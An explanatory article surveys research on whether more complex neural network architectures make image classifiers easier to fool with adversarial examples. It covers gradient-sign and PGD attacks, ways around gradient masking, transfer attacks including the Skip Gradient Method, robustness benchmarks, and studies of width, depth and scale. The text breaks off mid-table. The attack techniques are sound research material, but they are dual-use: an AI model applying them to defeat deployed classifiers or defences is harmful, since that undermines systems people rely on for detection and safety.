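# Does a more complicated neural network architecture make a model easier to attack?

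## What counts as a complicated architecture, and what counts as an attack

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a computer sets by working through examples. Such networks label photographs, transcribe speech and write text. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed that they could take an image a network classified correctly and make the network misclassify it by changing the pixels so slightly that a person would hardly notice. They called the altered images adversarial examples. Engineers have since built networks with many more parts, and each new part may make attacks easier or harder. Whether complicated networks are easier to attack has no single answer, partly because "complicated" and "attack" can each mean several things.

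### Networks as chains of layers

An image enters a network as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel (three if the image is in colour). The network passes that list through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A three-layer network computes

f(x) = f₃(f₂(f₁(x)))

where x is the input. A common kind of layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds a constant to each result and replaces anything negative with zero. In a classifier the last layer gives one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the answer. The architecture is the layout of these computations: how many layers there are, how wide they are and what feeds into what. Training then fills that layout with weights. Two networks can share an architecture and differ enormously in how easy they are to fool, so a fair test of an architecture has to hold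 the training fixed.

People call an architecture complicated when it has more parameters (weights and other learned numbers), more layers, or more kinds of component, or when its computation changes with the input. A component is a part with its own job, such as a shortcut that carries numbers past a layer. These properties often occur together, but a network can have one without the others. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made the layers of an image classifier ten times wider, which added many parameters but no depth. In a design called a mixture of experts, a router sends each input to one or a few of several sub-networks. Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues (2022) explain in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts* that this lets a designer add parameters while keeping the computation for each input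 about the same. A network that can stop early on easy images needs few extra parameters, but the amount of computation it does depends on the image. Because these designs add different kinds of complexity, experiments on wider layers are poor evidence about routers.

### How to fool a classifier

Random changes are a bad way to attack a classifier. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until a person could barely read them, and the classifier still got about half of them right. When they instead searched for changes that increased the network's error, changes about sixteen times smaller reduced its accuracy to zero.

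The attacker's problem is to find the worst change within a budget:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here y is the correct label, and L is the loss, which grows as the network's output moves away from y. The change to the image is δ, and ε is the perturbation budget. The double bars denote a norm, which measures size. Many papers use the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm, the straight-line length of the whole change, is also common. For small photographs with pixel values between 0 and 1, a typical ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, or eight steps on the 255-step brightness scale of an ordinary image file.

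Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a large network, so attackers usually follow the gradient, which lists how fast the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed moving every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

where ∇L is the gradient. Take a classifier with two pixels, a and b, and a single score, 3a − 2b. A positive score means "cat" and a negative one "dog". A picture of a cat has a = 0.5 and b = 0.6, so its score is 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3. The budget is 0.1 per pixel. Darkening a lowers the score, and so does brightening b, so the attacker sets a = 0.4 and b = 0.7. The score becomes 1.2 − 1.4 = −0.2, and the answer flips to "dog". No other pair of full-budget moves works: brightening both pixels gives 0.4, darkening both gives 0.2, and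 brightening a while darkening b gives 0.8.

The score fell by 0.5, which is the budget times the combined size of the weights, 0.1 × (3 + 2). Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation of adversarial examples on this calculation. With n inputs, weights of average size m and a budget of ε, the shift is εmn, so it grows with the number of pixels even when the budget for each pixel stays the same. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, contains 3,072 numbers, so a budget of 8/255 can move a linear score by about 96 times the average weight. This argument doesn't require a complicated network. A linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6% got 99% wrong after one gradient-sign step with a budget of 0.25.

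For a linear model, one step is the exact worst case. A deep network bends, so the direction that raises the loss at the original image may be the wrong one a short distance away. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ))]

The step size is α, and Π moves any pixel value outside the budget back to the budget's limit. Mądry and colleagues argued that no attack using only gradients is much stronger than PGD. With a budget of 8/255, a CIFAR-10 network they had hardened correctly classified 56.1% of images under the single-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty.

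### What the attacker knows and wants

A threat model defines what the attacker knows, can change and wants. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the details of any defence, and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see the model's internals and has to work from its outputs or from another model. In the latter case, called a transfer attack, the attacker builds adversarial examples on one model, the surrogate, and uses them against another, the target. Transfer attacks can work because different networks make some of the same mistakes. Szegedy and colleagues found that images made to fool one network often fooled others with a different number of layers or different training data.

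Transfer attacks are usually weaker, though, and sometimes much weaker. Seven steps of PGD cut the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' hardened network from 87.3% to 50.0%. When they ran the same attack on an independently trained copy and used the resulting images against the original network, its accuracy was 64.2%. When they generated the images on a network trained only on ordinary images, it was 86.0%. A network that resists transferred examples may therefore still be vulnerable to an attacker who has its weights.

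An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence, using knowledge of how that defence works. It need not follow a standard method. Designing one takes effort, which is one reason inventors of defences often do it badly.

Most research on adversarial examples assumes that the attacker wants a wrong output. Other aims become possible as an architecture gains parts, and accuracy under PGD does not measure them. If the amount of computation depends on the input, an attacker may want to slow the model down, to run up costs or delay other users. If data from several users pass through a shared component, one user may want to learn what another sent. The network's supplier may want to hide a trigger in it, so that a particular pattern in an input produces an output the supplier chose.

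### Measuring robustness

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack of stated strength. Ideally it would account for every change allowed at that strength, but this is intractable to compute in general, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench*. A real attack gives only an upper bound because it may miss a change that works, so a poor attack makes a network look more robust than it is.

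The defence with the best record is adversarial training, which runs an attack such as PGD on the current network at each stage of learning, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the resulting images. It lowers accuracy on ordinary images. The widened CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% with normal training and 87.3% with adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 184 hardened models with ordinary ones of the same or a closely related architecture and still found average losses of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the dataset and the budget.

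By 2020, many defences had looked strong only because their inventors had tested them with poor attacks. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that halve their step size when progress stalls and restart from the best point so far. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change to the input that alters the model's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses repeated queries instead of gradients. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models and got lower robust accuracy than the original papers in nearly every case, by more than ten points for 13 of them. They offered it as a minimum test.

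RobustBench is a public leaderboard that scores models with AutoAttack at fixed budgets and adds results from any stronger attacks people find. The top CIFAR-10 entry in Bunzel's survey, at the 8/255 budget, classifies 93.6% of ordinary images correctly and 75.28% of attacked ones. The highest achievable accuracy on attacked images may be well below 100%. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people the altered images that fooled their best model and estimated that human accuracy levels off near 90%, because some of those images no longer match their original labels.

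The leaderboard leaves out some of the architectural additions that would be most useful to rank. It excludes networks whose gradients are zero, networks with randomness in their computation, and networks that run an optimisation loop before answering. Croce and colleagues exclude these designs because they often defeat standard attacks without being much safer.

The usual reason for such false strength is gradient masking, where the network is still easy to fool but its gradient no longer shows which changes would fool it. Suppose a designer rounds each pixel to one decimal place before passing it to the two-pixel classifier. A tiny change to a pixel now usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and PGD stays where it started. The classifier still labels the picture with a = 0.4 and b = 0.7 as a dog.

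Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, traced gradient masking to three causes: operations that break the gradient, such as rounding; randomness that scrambles it; and very long computations in which it vanishes or explodes. Any of these can come from the architecture, whether or not the designer intended it. An attacker who knows the design can get around rounding by running the network normally but computing the gradient as though the rounding step left its input unchanged. The attacker can get around randomness by averaging the gradient over many random draws. Seven of the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues examined relied on masking.

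An attacker can also get around a defense by using the gradients of a surrogate model. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), adversarial examples built on a surrogate fooled one defended model up to 71.25% of the time. Hardening the model against larger input changes stopped that attack.

There are warning signs. Athalye and colleagues list five:

- a single gradient step beats a repeated attack;
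- a black-box attack beats a white-box one;
- an attack with no limit on its budget still fails on some inputs;
- random search finds adversarial examples where gradients find none;
- a larger budget brings no more success.

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that these signs do not cover every case, so their absence is only weak evidence that a model's gradients are not obfuscated.

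We can also assess robustness without running an attack, by measuring how steep the function is. The Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of change in a function's output to change in its input. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) describes it loosely as a bound on slope. For the two-pixel classifier, the constant is 5 when the size of an input change is the largest change to any pixel. The cat's score was 0.3, so an attack with a budget below 0.3 / 5 = 0.06 cannot flip the answer. When each class has its own score, an attacker can lower the right one and raise a rival at the same time. The answer is then guaranteed to stay the same for any ℓ∞ budget below the gap between the top two scores divided by twice the constant. *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (2024) gives this condition.

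In a chain of layers, bounds on these constants multiply. Szegedy and colleagues calculated bounds for eight layers of AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, and got values between 2.75 and 11, with a product of about 790,000. Each further layer with a bound above 1 makes the product larger, but this doesn't prove that depth makes a network easier to attack, because these are upper bounds. A large upper bound doesn't show that adversarial examples exist, although a small one does rule them out.

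### The case against complexity and the case for it

In *A Plea for Simplicity*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (1999) wrote that "the worst enemy of security is complexity." He argued that ordinary testing can show that a product works, but not that it prevents everything it should prevent. That requires analysing the system, and every option, interface and interaction makes the analysis harder. Interactions increase fastest, since ten parts form 45 pairs and twenty form 190.

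In *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface*, Manadhata and Wing (2011) proved part of this intuition. A system's attack surface is, roughly, all the points at which an attacker can influence the system or learn from it. They count the routines that take data in or send data out, the channels that connect to them, and the stored data that outsiders can touch. If a new version of a system keeps all of these and adds one more, every potential attack on the old version is still a potential attack on the new one, and there is at least one new potential attack. Manadhata and Wing add that a large attack surface does not imply many actual vulnerabilities. Later versions also don't always have larger surfaces. In earlier measurements that they describe, Windows Server 2003 had the smallest attack surface of seven versions of Windows.

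The theorem fits some neural networks better than others. A router that handles many users' inputs together may open a channel between those users, and the theorem's logic applies there. But an attacker reaches a deep image classifier the same way as a shallow one, through its input pixels. The theorem also assumes that the rest of the system stays the same, whereas adding a layer normally means retraining, which changes the other weights, so attacks that worked on the old network may not work on the new one.

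The opposing argument starts from a limitation of linear models such as the two-pixel classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues observe that a linear model cannot keep its output constant around each training example and still give different outputs to different examples, whereas a network with a large enough hidden layer can. In Mądry and colleagues' geometric version of the argument, a robust classifier has to get a whole box around each data point on the right side of a boundary, not just the point itself. A straight line that separates the points may cut through the boxes, and going around them takes a more complicated boundary.

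Their experiments supported this. Small networks that could learn a task from ordinary images assigned every image to the same class when trained against PGD, while larger networks could still learn the task. A later theorem, which Puigcerver and colleagues summarise, also supports this. If a function fits its training data, its minimum possible Lipschitz constant is higher when it has fewer parameters.

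A network that can represent a smooth function may still fail to learn one. If two classes lie at least a distance c apart, a function that runs from +1 to −1 across the gap needs a slope of only 2/c, and it withstands any change smaller than c/2. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* proves that such a function exists, but also reports that extra capacity did little to improve the guarantees that training methods of the time could reach. The case for complexity is that a model can be too simple to be robust, and it does not follow that any particular addition helps.

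So the two arguments can both be right about the same network. Schneier's concerns how many ways in there are and how well anyone understands them, while the geometric one concerns the shape of the function behind a single entrance. A new component could smooth that function and open another entrance at once. For any such component there are three questions to ask:

1. Is the network easier to fool in the usual way? Answering this takes two networks that differ in the component and in as little else as possible, under the same training, budget and attack.
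2. Does the component make a new kind of attack possible? One working demonstration is enough for a yes, though how much it matters depends on the access the attacker needed.
3. If the network looks safer, does the gain survive an adaptive attack? Until somebody who knows the design has made a serious attempt to break it, a high robust accuracy may be nothing more than gradient masking.

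## Size alone: more parameters, more width, more depth

The simplest way to make a network more complicated is to enlarge it without adding new kinds of parts. A wider layer outputs more numbers, and a deeper network has more layers. Extra size doesn't enable new kinds of attack, but it may make the network easier or harder to fool with existing ones, and researchers have reported both effects.

### How many parameters a smooth function needs

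Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a model with too few parameters cannot fit noisy data closely and also be smooth. Take N training examples, each a list of D numbers, and a family of functions with P adjustable parameters. With high probability, every function in the family that fits the examples more closely than the noise level satisfies

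Lip(f) ≥ c · (η/σ) · √(ND/P)

Lip(f) is the Lipschitz constant, with straight-line distance as the measure of change. The noise level σ² is the part of the labels' variance that the inputs do not explain, and η is how far the mean squared error on the training examples falls below it. The factor c stands for constants and logarithms. The theorem has three assumptions:

- A small change to the parameters changes the function only slightly, and no parameter is enormous (its size may grow only as a polynomial in N and D).
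- The inputs come from a distribution with a property called isoperimetry, or from a mixture of such distributions. Isoperimetry means that any smooth function stays close to its average on nearly all inputs. High-dimensional Gaussian distributions have this property, and so do uniform distributions on a sphere.
- The labels contain some noise. Without noise, a small family might happen to contain a smooth function that fits perfectly.

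To sketch the proof, suppose the labels are random, about half +1 and half −1, and we pick one function with Lipschitz constant L before looking at the data. The function stays near its average almost everywhere, so it cannot equal +1 on a large share of inputs and −1 on another large share. It takes at least one of these values with probability at most about exp(−D/L²), so the chance that it fits all N examples by luck is about exp(−ND/L²). A family with P parameters contains roughly exp(P) noticeably different functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if P is at least about ND/L², which means L must be at least about √(ND/P).

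CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so ND is 153.6 million. The square root of ND divided by the number of parameters is about 3.9 for 10 million parameters and about 2.0 for 40 million, so quadrupling the parameters halves the minimum slope. The formula leaves out constants, so these numbers are not the slopes of any actual network. Bubeck and Sellke also expect a smaller "effective" dimension to replace D, because photographs vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels.

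Bubeck and Sellke applied their formula to real networks in a comparison they call highly speculative. In the adversarial training experiments of Mądry and colleagues on MNIST, which has 60,000 handwritten digits for training, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at around 3 million. With an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the formula gives a requirement of roughly 1 to 10 million parameters. The old rule of thumb, about one parameter per example, gives only tens of thousands. For ImageNet, which has more than a million larger photographs, Bubeck and Sellke's estimate was 10 to 100 billion parameters. Networks being trained for robustness on ImageNet at the time had between 100 million and 1 billion.

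A lower bound of this kind allows robustness but does not guarantee it. Adding parameters reduces the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, but training can still produce a function whose constant is far above the bound. A function near the bound may also be useless. Bubeck and Sellke describe one with N(D+1) parameters that stores every training example and places a smooth bump of the right height on each. It fits the training data and is steep nowhere, but it returns zero for any input at a distance of 1 or more from all the stored examples, which makes it uninformative for most new inputs. The theorem concerns the fit to training examples, whereas robust accuracy concerns images the network has not seen. The bound also applies only to functions that fit the training data more closely than the noise level, so a designer can avoid it by stopping training early.

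The theorem gives little guidance on how to arrange the parameters. In the version for deep networks, the number of layers multiplies P under the square root, but this apparent advantage of depth over width nearly disappears if the product of the layers' individual slope bounds stays moderate, as designers usually try to ensure. The limit on the size of the parameters matters more, because without it the theorem can fail once a network has three layers, as Bubeck and Sellke show. Mathematicians are still working on the assumptions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) deals with dropping the isoperimetry assumption, *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) with two-layer networks whose weights can be any size, and *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) with inputs from a broad class of distributions that includes the Gaussian.

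### Larger images

Another theorem puts the blame on the size of the image and clears the layout of the network. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, start from a single neuron connected to D pixels. Before training, engineers usually give such a neuron random weights with a typical size of 1/√D, because the sum of D random contributions then stays about the same size whatever D is. The largest shift an attacker can cause, which is the budget ε times the number of inputs times the average weight, is then

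ε × D × 1/√D = ε√D

Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted that vulnerability would grow in proportion to D, but they had kept the size of the weights fixed. Under the corrected formula, doubling an image's height and width quadruples D but only doubles the vulnerability.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the same square root holds for deep networks, however the layers connect. Extra layers and width create more paths from each pixel to the output, but the usual starting weights are smaller by exactly enough to compensate. The proof covers fully connected layers and convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, but not networks with shortcuts between layers. It applies to networks before training, and assumes independent random weights and layers that set about half their values to zero.

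To see whether the effect survives training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels. They trained similar networks with the same number of parameters at each size. After ordinary training, vulnerability still rose with √D, though accuracy on unaltered images did not change. Stronger adversarial training reduced the rise and eventually removed it, at about the point where accuracy on unaltered images began to fall. In a separate test with photographs that were 256 pixels a side without enlargement, adversarial training worked better on the full images than on shrunken copies, so reducing resolution is a poor defence.

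If layout makes no difference before training, any effect of a network's size must come from training. That effect can also depend on the task. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) compares 16 trained models at each of several image sizes from 64 to 400 pixels. On one dataset, an adversarially trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, was the most robust at every image size. On another, an adversarially trained MobileNet, a much smaller network designed for phones, was the most robust at the two smallest image sizes.

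### Size under adversarial training

Larger networks have improved robustness most reliably under adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' small networks failed to learn at all when trained against PGD, and for some years afterwards researchers generally assumed that more capacity meant more robustness. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, tested this assumption by varying a standard network, WideResNet-34-10. It has 34 layers, most of them in three consecutive stages of five blocks each, and its convolutional layers have ten times the usual number of filters. Huang and colleagues gave each stage 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks and trained all 125 combinations against ten-step PGD on CIFAR-10. They then tested the networks against twenty-step PGD, at a budget of 8/255.

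More parameters did not reliably make networks more robust. Some networks with over 80 million parameters were less robust than others with 20 million, and networks with about 20 million differed in robustness by around six points. The five most robust networks all had only one or three blocks in the last stage. The most robust had nine blocks in the first stage, seven in the second and one in the last, with about half as many parameters as the standard design, which ranked 45th. Removing blocks from either of the first two stages always reduced robustness. Narrowing the last stage worked about as well as shortening it, but removing it lowered robustness by two points.

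Huang and colleagues then took the network with the narrowed last stage and scaled its width up and down:

| Parameters (millions) | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 1.07 | 80.61% | 50.90% |
| 4.27 | 84.31% | 54.07% |
| 17.05 | 87.00% | 54.99% |
| 38.33 | 87.68% | 55.33% |
| 68.12 | 88.12% | 55.35% |

The first fourfold increase in parameters brought 3.2 points of robust accuracy. The next sixteenfold increase brought 1.3.

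Under the stronger AutoAttack, the benefit of a better shape was modest. The reshaped network with 68 million parameters scored 50.0%, against 49.2% for a conventional one with 66 million. With TRADES, a form of adversarial training that explicitly balances ordinary and robust accuracy, the scores were 53.5% and 51.8%. When Huang and colleagues added 500,000 training images and used a method suited to them, both networks passed 60%, a far larger gain than the new shape had given, and the gap between them shrank to 0.6 points.

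Later work on convolutional networks supports putting more of the parameters in the earlier stages. *RobArch* (2023) starts from ResNet-50, whose four stages have 3, 4, 6 and 3 blocks, and changes these to 5, 8, 13 and 1. Networks with five or six stages were significantly less robust. Combining three width settings that had each helped separately also made the model less robust. *Robust Principles* (2023) reports gains from three design rules across networks of 26 to 267 million parameters. AutoAttack accuracy rose by one to three percentage points on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and by four to nine on ImageNet. A ResNet-101, for example, went from 39.78% to 46.26% on ImageNet. Careful design therefore seems to matter more on larger images, though even there more than half of the attacked images are still misclassified.

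The layout of these designs is fixed before training. *GRAPE* (2026) describes a method that starts with a small network and adds capacity during adversarial training, whereas pruning starts with a large network and removes parts. The paper's reason is that capacity "is not a one-dimensional concept", since width, depth and the distribution of filters across stages can each affect robustness separately.

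### Depth under ordinary training

Without adversarial training, extra depth has often made networks easier to attack. *Chaos Theory and Adversarial Robustness* (Kent, 2022) treats a network's layers as successive moments in time and measures how much a small disturbance grows as it passes through them. Its "susceptibility ratio" is the size of the change in the output divided by that of the change in the input, averaged over images and attack strengths. Kent trained plain convolutional networks on photographs of food, with 2 to 64 layers and 32 to 256 filters per layer. With 32 filters, the ratio rose from 579 at two layers to 3,163 at 32 layers, then fell to 2,046 at 64. Width had little effect. At two layers, the ratio stayed between 577 and 610 for all four widths.

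A large change in the output scores does not necessarily change the answer. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by ten would multiply this ratio by ten but leave every classification the same. Kent therefore also measured accuracy after an attack, which fell as susceptibility rose, with a correlation of −0.91. ResNets, which have shortcuts around their layers, were an exception to the trend, with a ratio of 781 for 18 layers and 847 for 152.

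elShehaby and Matrawy (2025), in *Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks*, compared two kinds of data. They trained fully connected networks with one to five hidden layers to detect malicious network traffic from 78 features, and trained the same designs on MNIST digits. They then attacked both with a single gradient-sign step. The parameter counts here follow from the layer widths they give.

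| Hidden layers | Parameters in the traffic detector | Malicious traffic caught, budget 0.08 | Malicious traffic caught, budget 0.1 | MNIST accuracy, budget 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,121 | 93.3% | 70.0% | 35.3% |
| 2 | 13,505 | 88.5% | 53.3% | 42.5% |
| 3 | 30,017 | 43.1% | 28.5% | 47.9% |
| 4 | 145,217 | 53.9% | 32.5% | 50.1% |
| 5 | 153,409 | 24.6% | 0% | 45.1% |

Without an attack, every detector caught at least 99.9% of the malicious traffic, so the extra layers added vulnerability without improving detection. The number of parameters does not explain the pattern. Adding a fourth hidden layer multiplied the parameters by almost five, yet the detector became slightly more robust. A fifth layer added only 6% more parameters, but the detector then caught no malicious traffic at the larger attack budget.

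elShehaby and Matrawy suggest that 78 features give an attacker little to work with, so a shallow detector is naturally hard to fool and depth removes that protection. An image with 784 pixels is easy to attack at any depth. This would fit the square-root rule, but the experiment has weaknesses. The attack changed the features directly, and real traffic that still did its malicious job might not be able to produce those changes. A single gradient-sign step is also a weak test. The digit classifiers got only 87% to 91% right before any attack, when small networks of this type normally exceed 95%, so the apparent benefit of depth on MNIST may come from poorly trained networks.

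A stronger attack on medical images gave a similar result. *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness for medical images* (Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues, 2022) compared a plain five-layer convolutional network with ResNets of 8, 20, 32 and 50 layers on chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions and scans of the retina. Each network was trained ten times on different splits of the data. All five networks did about equally well on unaltered images. Under a 20-step PGD attack, the five-layer network was the most robust on all three datasets, and the 8-layer ResNet was more robust than the 50-layer one.

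Rodriguez and colleagues call the five-layer network the least complex. It has the fewest layers, but its filters are large and their dimensions imply about 8.5 million weights, so it is not a small model. The attacks pushed each image towards the class to which the network gave the lowest probability. This is harder than causing any error at all, so all the networks probably look more robust than they are.

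After Rodriguez and colleagues trained the ResNets adversarially, the 8-layer network was still the most robust on X-rays and skin lesions, but the 50-layer network was the most robust on retinal scans. The retinal dataset was by far the largest, with 84,495 images against 5,863 X-rays, and it was the one on which the 50-layer network clearly had the best accuracy on unaltered images.

### Why the findings conflict

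An image counts toward robust accuracy only if the network classifies the original correctly and no allowed change alters its answer. Huang and colleagues measured the second condition separately and found that their smallest network was much more stable than larger ones, but it misclassified more of the original images.

Under ordinary training, small networks often classify the original images as well as large ones do, so extra size doesn't improve accuracy and mainly affects stability. Adversarial training is a much harder task, which a small network may be unable to learn. Extra capacity helps until the network is large enough to learn the task, and then the gains fade, as in Huang and colleagues' table. This explains most of the disagreement between Mądry and colleagues' results and those on medical images.

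Width and depth also affect stability differently. Huang and colleagues proved that for a network with random weights, the expected Lipschitz constant is at most a product with one factor per layer:

(√h₁ + √h₂) · σ

where h₁ and h₂ are the numbers of values entering and leaving the layer, and σ is here the typical size of its weights. They concluded that both wider and deeper networks have higher bounds. But suppose every layer has width h and the weights have their usual starting size, √(2/h). Each factor is then 2√h × √(2/h), or about 2.8, and the width cancels out. Each extra layer still multiplies the bound by 2.8. This is only an upper bound, and training changes the weights, but the calculation matches what Kent measured in plain networks. It also shows why a parameter count is a poor summary of size.

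Where the parameters go matters as well. When Huang and colleagues narrowed the first stage, the slopes inside that stage fell, but the slope of the whole network did not. Narrowing the last stage did reduce the slope of the whole network. They suspect this is because the last stage is closest to the output.

Some of the conflict may come from differences in training time. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) tested how stable classifications were in fully connected networks with layers from 128 to 2,048 units wide. Stability rose with width, except in eight-layer networks on MNIST, where it first fell. Networks of different widths had trained for different lengths of time, and the dip disappeared when every width was trained for seven passes through the data. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had earlier found that training past the point of lowest loss can add a little accuracy while badly damaging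 robustness. Comparisons of size that ignore training time may therefore be measuring the effect of training time instead.

The choice of attack can also change the answer. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 image models with masks, pasted objects, noise and changes of artistic style. On average, a tenfold increase in model size lowered the attacks' success rate by 13.4 points, and a tenfold increase in training data lowered it by 3.2. Larger models tended to have more training data (a correlation of 0.59), so the two effects are hard to separate. More importantly, none of these attacks used the model's gradients to search for the most damaging change, so the result gives little reason to expect large models to withstand PGD.

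### What more compute still buys

In adversarial training, a larger network also needs more data and computation. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) note that the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255 rose from 44% to 71% in about six years. They found that additional compute improves adversarial training less than it improves ordinary training.

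Bartoldson and colleagues measured the returns more closely. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on sets of up to 100 million artificial images resembling CIFAR-10. With ideal artificial data, their formula for the loss is

loss = A/P^α + B/N^β + E

where P is again the number of parameters and N the number of training images. A, B, α and β are positive constants that they fitted to the results, and E is the loss that remains however large P and N become. Adding parameters shrinks only the first term. When the second term is the larger one, a bigger network achieves little without more data, and Bartoldson and colleagues found that with good artificial images the two should grow at about the same rate.

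"Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies" concludes that the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of compute used to train it. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same total compute, beat it by about one percentage point, reaching 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack. The paper's best model was larger than both and reached 73.71% after training on 500 million images.

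Further gains along this route would take far more compute. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human accuracy, which they put near 90% on these attacked images, would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations even with unlimited data. That would occupy 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024 for about 3,000 years. Their own largest training run took over 10²¹ operations. Gaining about 16 more points would thus take up to a billion times as much compute, an average of roughly two points for each tenfold increase.

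Progress on the leaderboard has since been slow. Bunzel's 2026 survey includes 98 models at this budget, dating from 2018 to 2024. The best scores 75.28%, only 1.6 points above the record set by Bartoldson and colleagues, and is a modified version of the same 94-layer design they used.

Developers can also use extra compute when a model answers instead of when it trains. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) discusses an earlier defence that gave models more computation when answering to help them follow their security instructions. The defence lost its effectiveness against attacks on images, even fairly weak ones. The paper's explanation is that a model has to be robust enough to make sense of the attacked image before further computation can help. On that view, computation at answer time can add to the benefits of adversarial training but cannot replace it.

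## Skip connections and batch normalization

Most deep image networks contain skip connections and batch normalization. A skip connection, or shortcut, carries numbers past a group of layers unchanged. Batch normalization rescales the numbers inside the network, which makes training faster and more stable. Both add few parameters or none, and researchers have blamed both for making networks easier to attack. The evidence against shortcuts comes from transfer attacks, while the evidence against batch normalization comes mostly from direct attacks, so the two claims mean different things.

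### How a shortcut changes the gradient

A network with shortcuts is a chain of blocks. Each block sends its input z through a few layers, which together compute a function f, and adds the result to z:

output = z + f(z)

The layers that compute f make up the block's residual module. The shortcut gives the gradient a second way back to the image. To keep the algebra simple, treat each z as a single number. If z rises by a small amount, the output rises by that amount plus f′ times it, where f′ is the slope of f, so the slope of the whole block is 1 + f′. For three blocks with input z₀ and output z₃, the chain rule gives

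dL/dz₀ = dL/dz₃ · (1 + f₃′)(1 + f₂′)(1 + f₁′)

Multiplying out the brackets gives eight terms, one for each route through the blocks. The term 1 belongs to the route that takes every shortcut, f₁′ to the route that passes through only the first residual module, and f₁′f₂′f₃′ to the route that takes no shortcuts.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Skip Connections Matter*, proposed an attack called the Skip Gradient Method, which multiplies each f′ by a decay factor γ between 0 and 1:

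(1 + γf₃′)(1 + γf₂′)(1 + γf₁′)

Decay multiplies the contribution of a route through one residual module by γ and a route through two by γ², and leaves the pure shortcut route unchanged. If there are three modules and every f′ is 0.5, the product without decay is 1.5³ = 3.375, and the pure shortcut contributes 1, or about 30% of it. With γ = 0.5, the product is 1.25³ ≈ 1.95, and the pure shortcut's share rises to 51%. The share of the route through all three modules falls from 3.7% to 0.8%.

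PGD uses only the sign of the gradient for each pixel, so the smaller total makes no difference. In this one-number example the sign doesn't change either. In a real network, however, each f′ is a large matrix, and the gradients through different routes can have opposite signs for the same pixel. Changing the routes' shares of the total changes which pixels the attack brightens and which it darkens. The attacker alters only the gradient calculation, so the surrogate still classifies images exactly as before. The method needs no extra computation.

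### Better transfer attacks

Wu and colleagues first noticed the effect in ResNet-18. When they let the gradient bypass the last two residual modules, the resulting images fooled a different network, VGG19, 62.1% of the time instead of 52.5%.

They then tested eight surrogates on 5,000 ImageNet photographs that all eight classified correctly. The attack could change each pixel by up to 16 of 255 brightness steps, a common limit for transfer attacks but twice the usual limit for CIFAR-10. They ran ten steps of PGD on each surrogate, first with no decay and then with γ = 0.5, and tested the resulting images on Inception V3, a network without skip connections.

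| Surrogate | Inception V3 fooled, plain PGD | Inception V3 fooled, Skip Gradient Method |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 23.2% | 28.9% |
| ResNet-34 | 24.4% | 43.4% |
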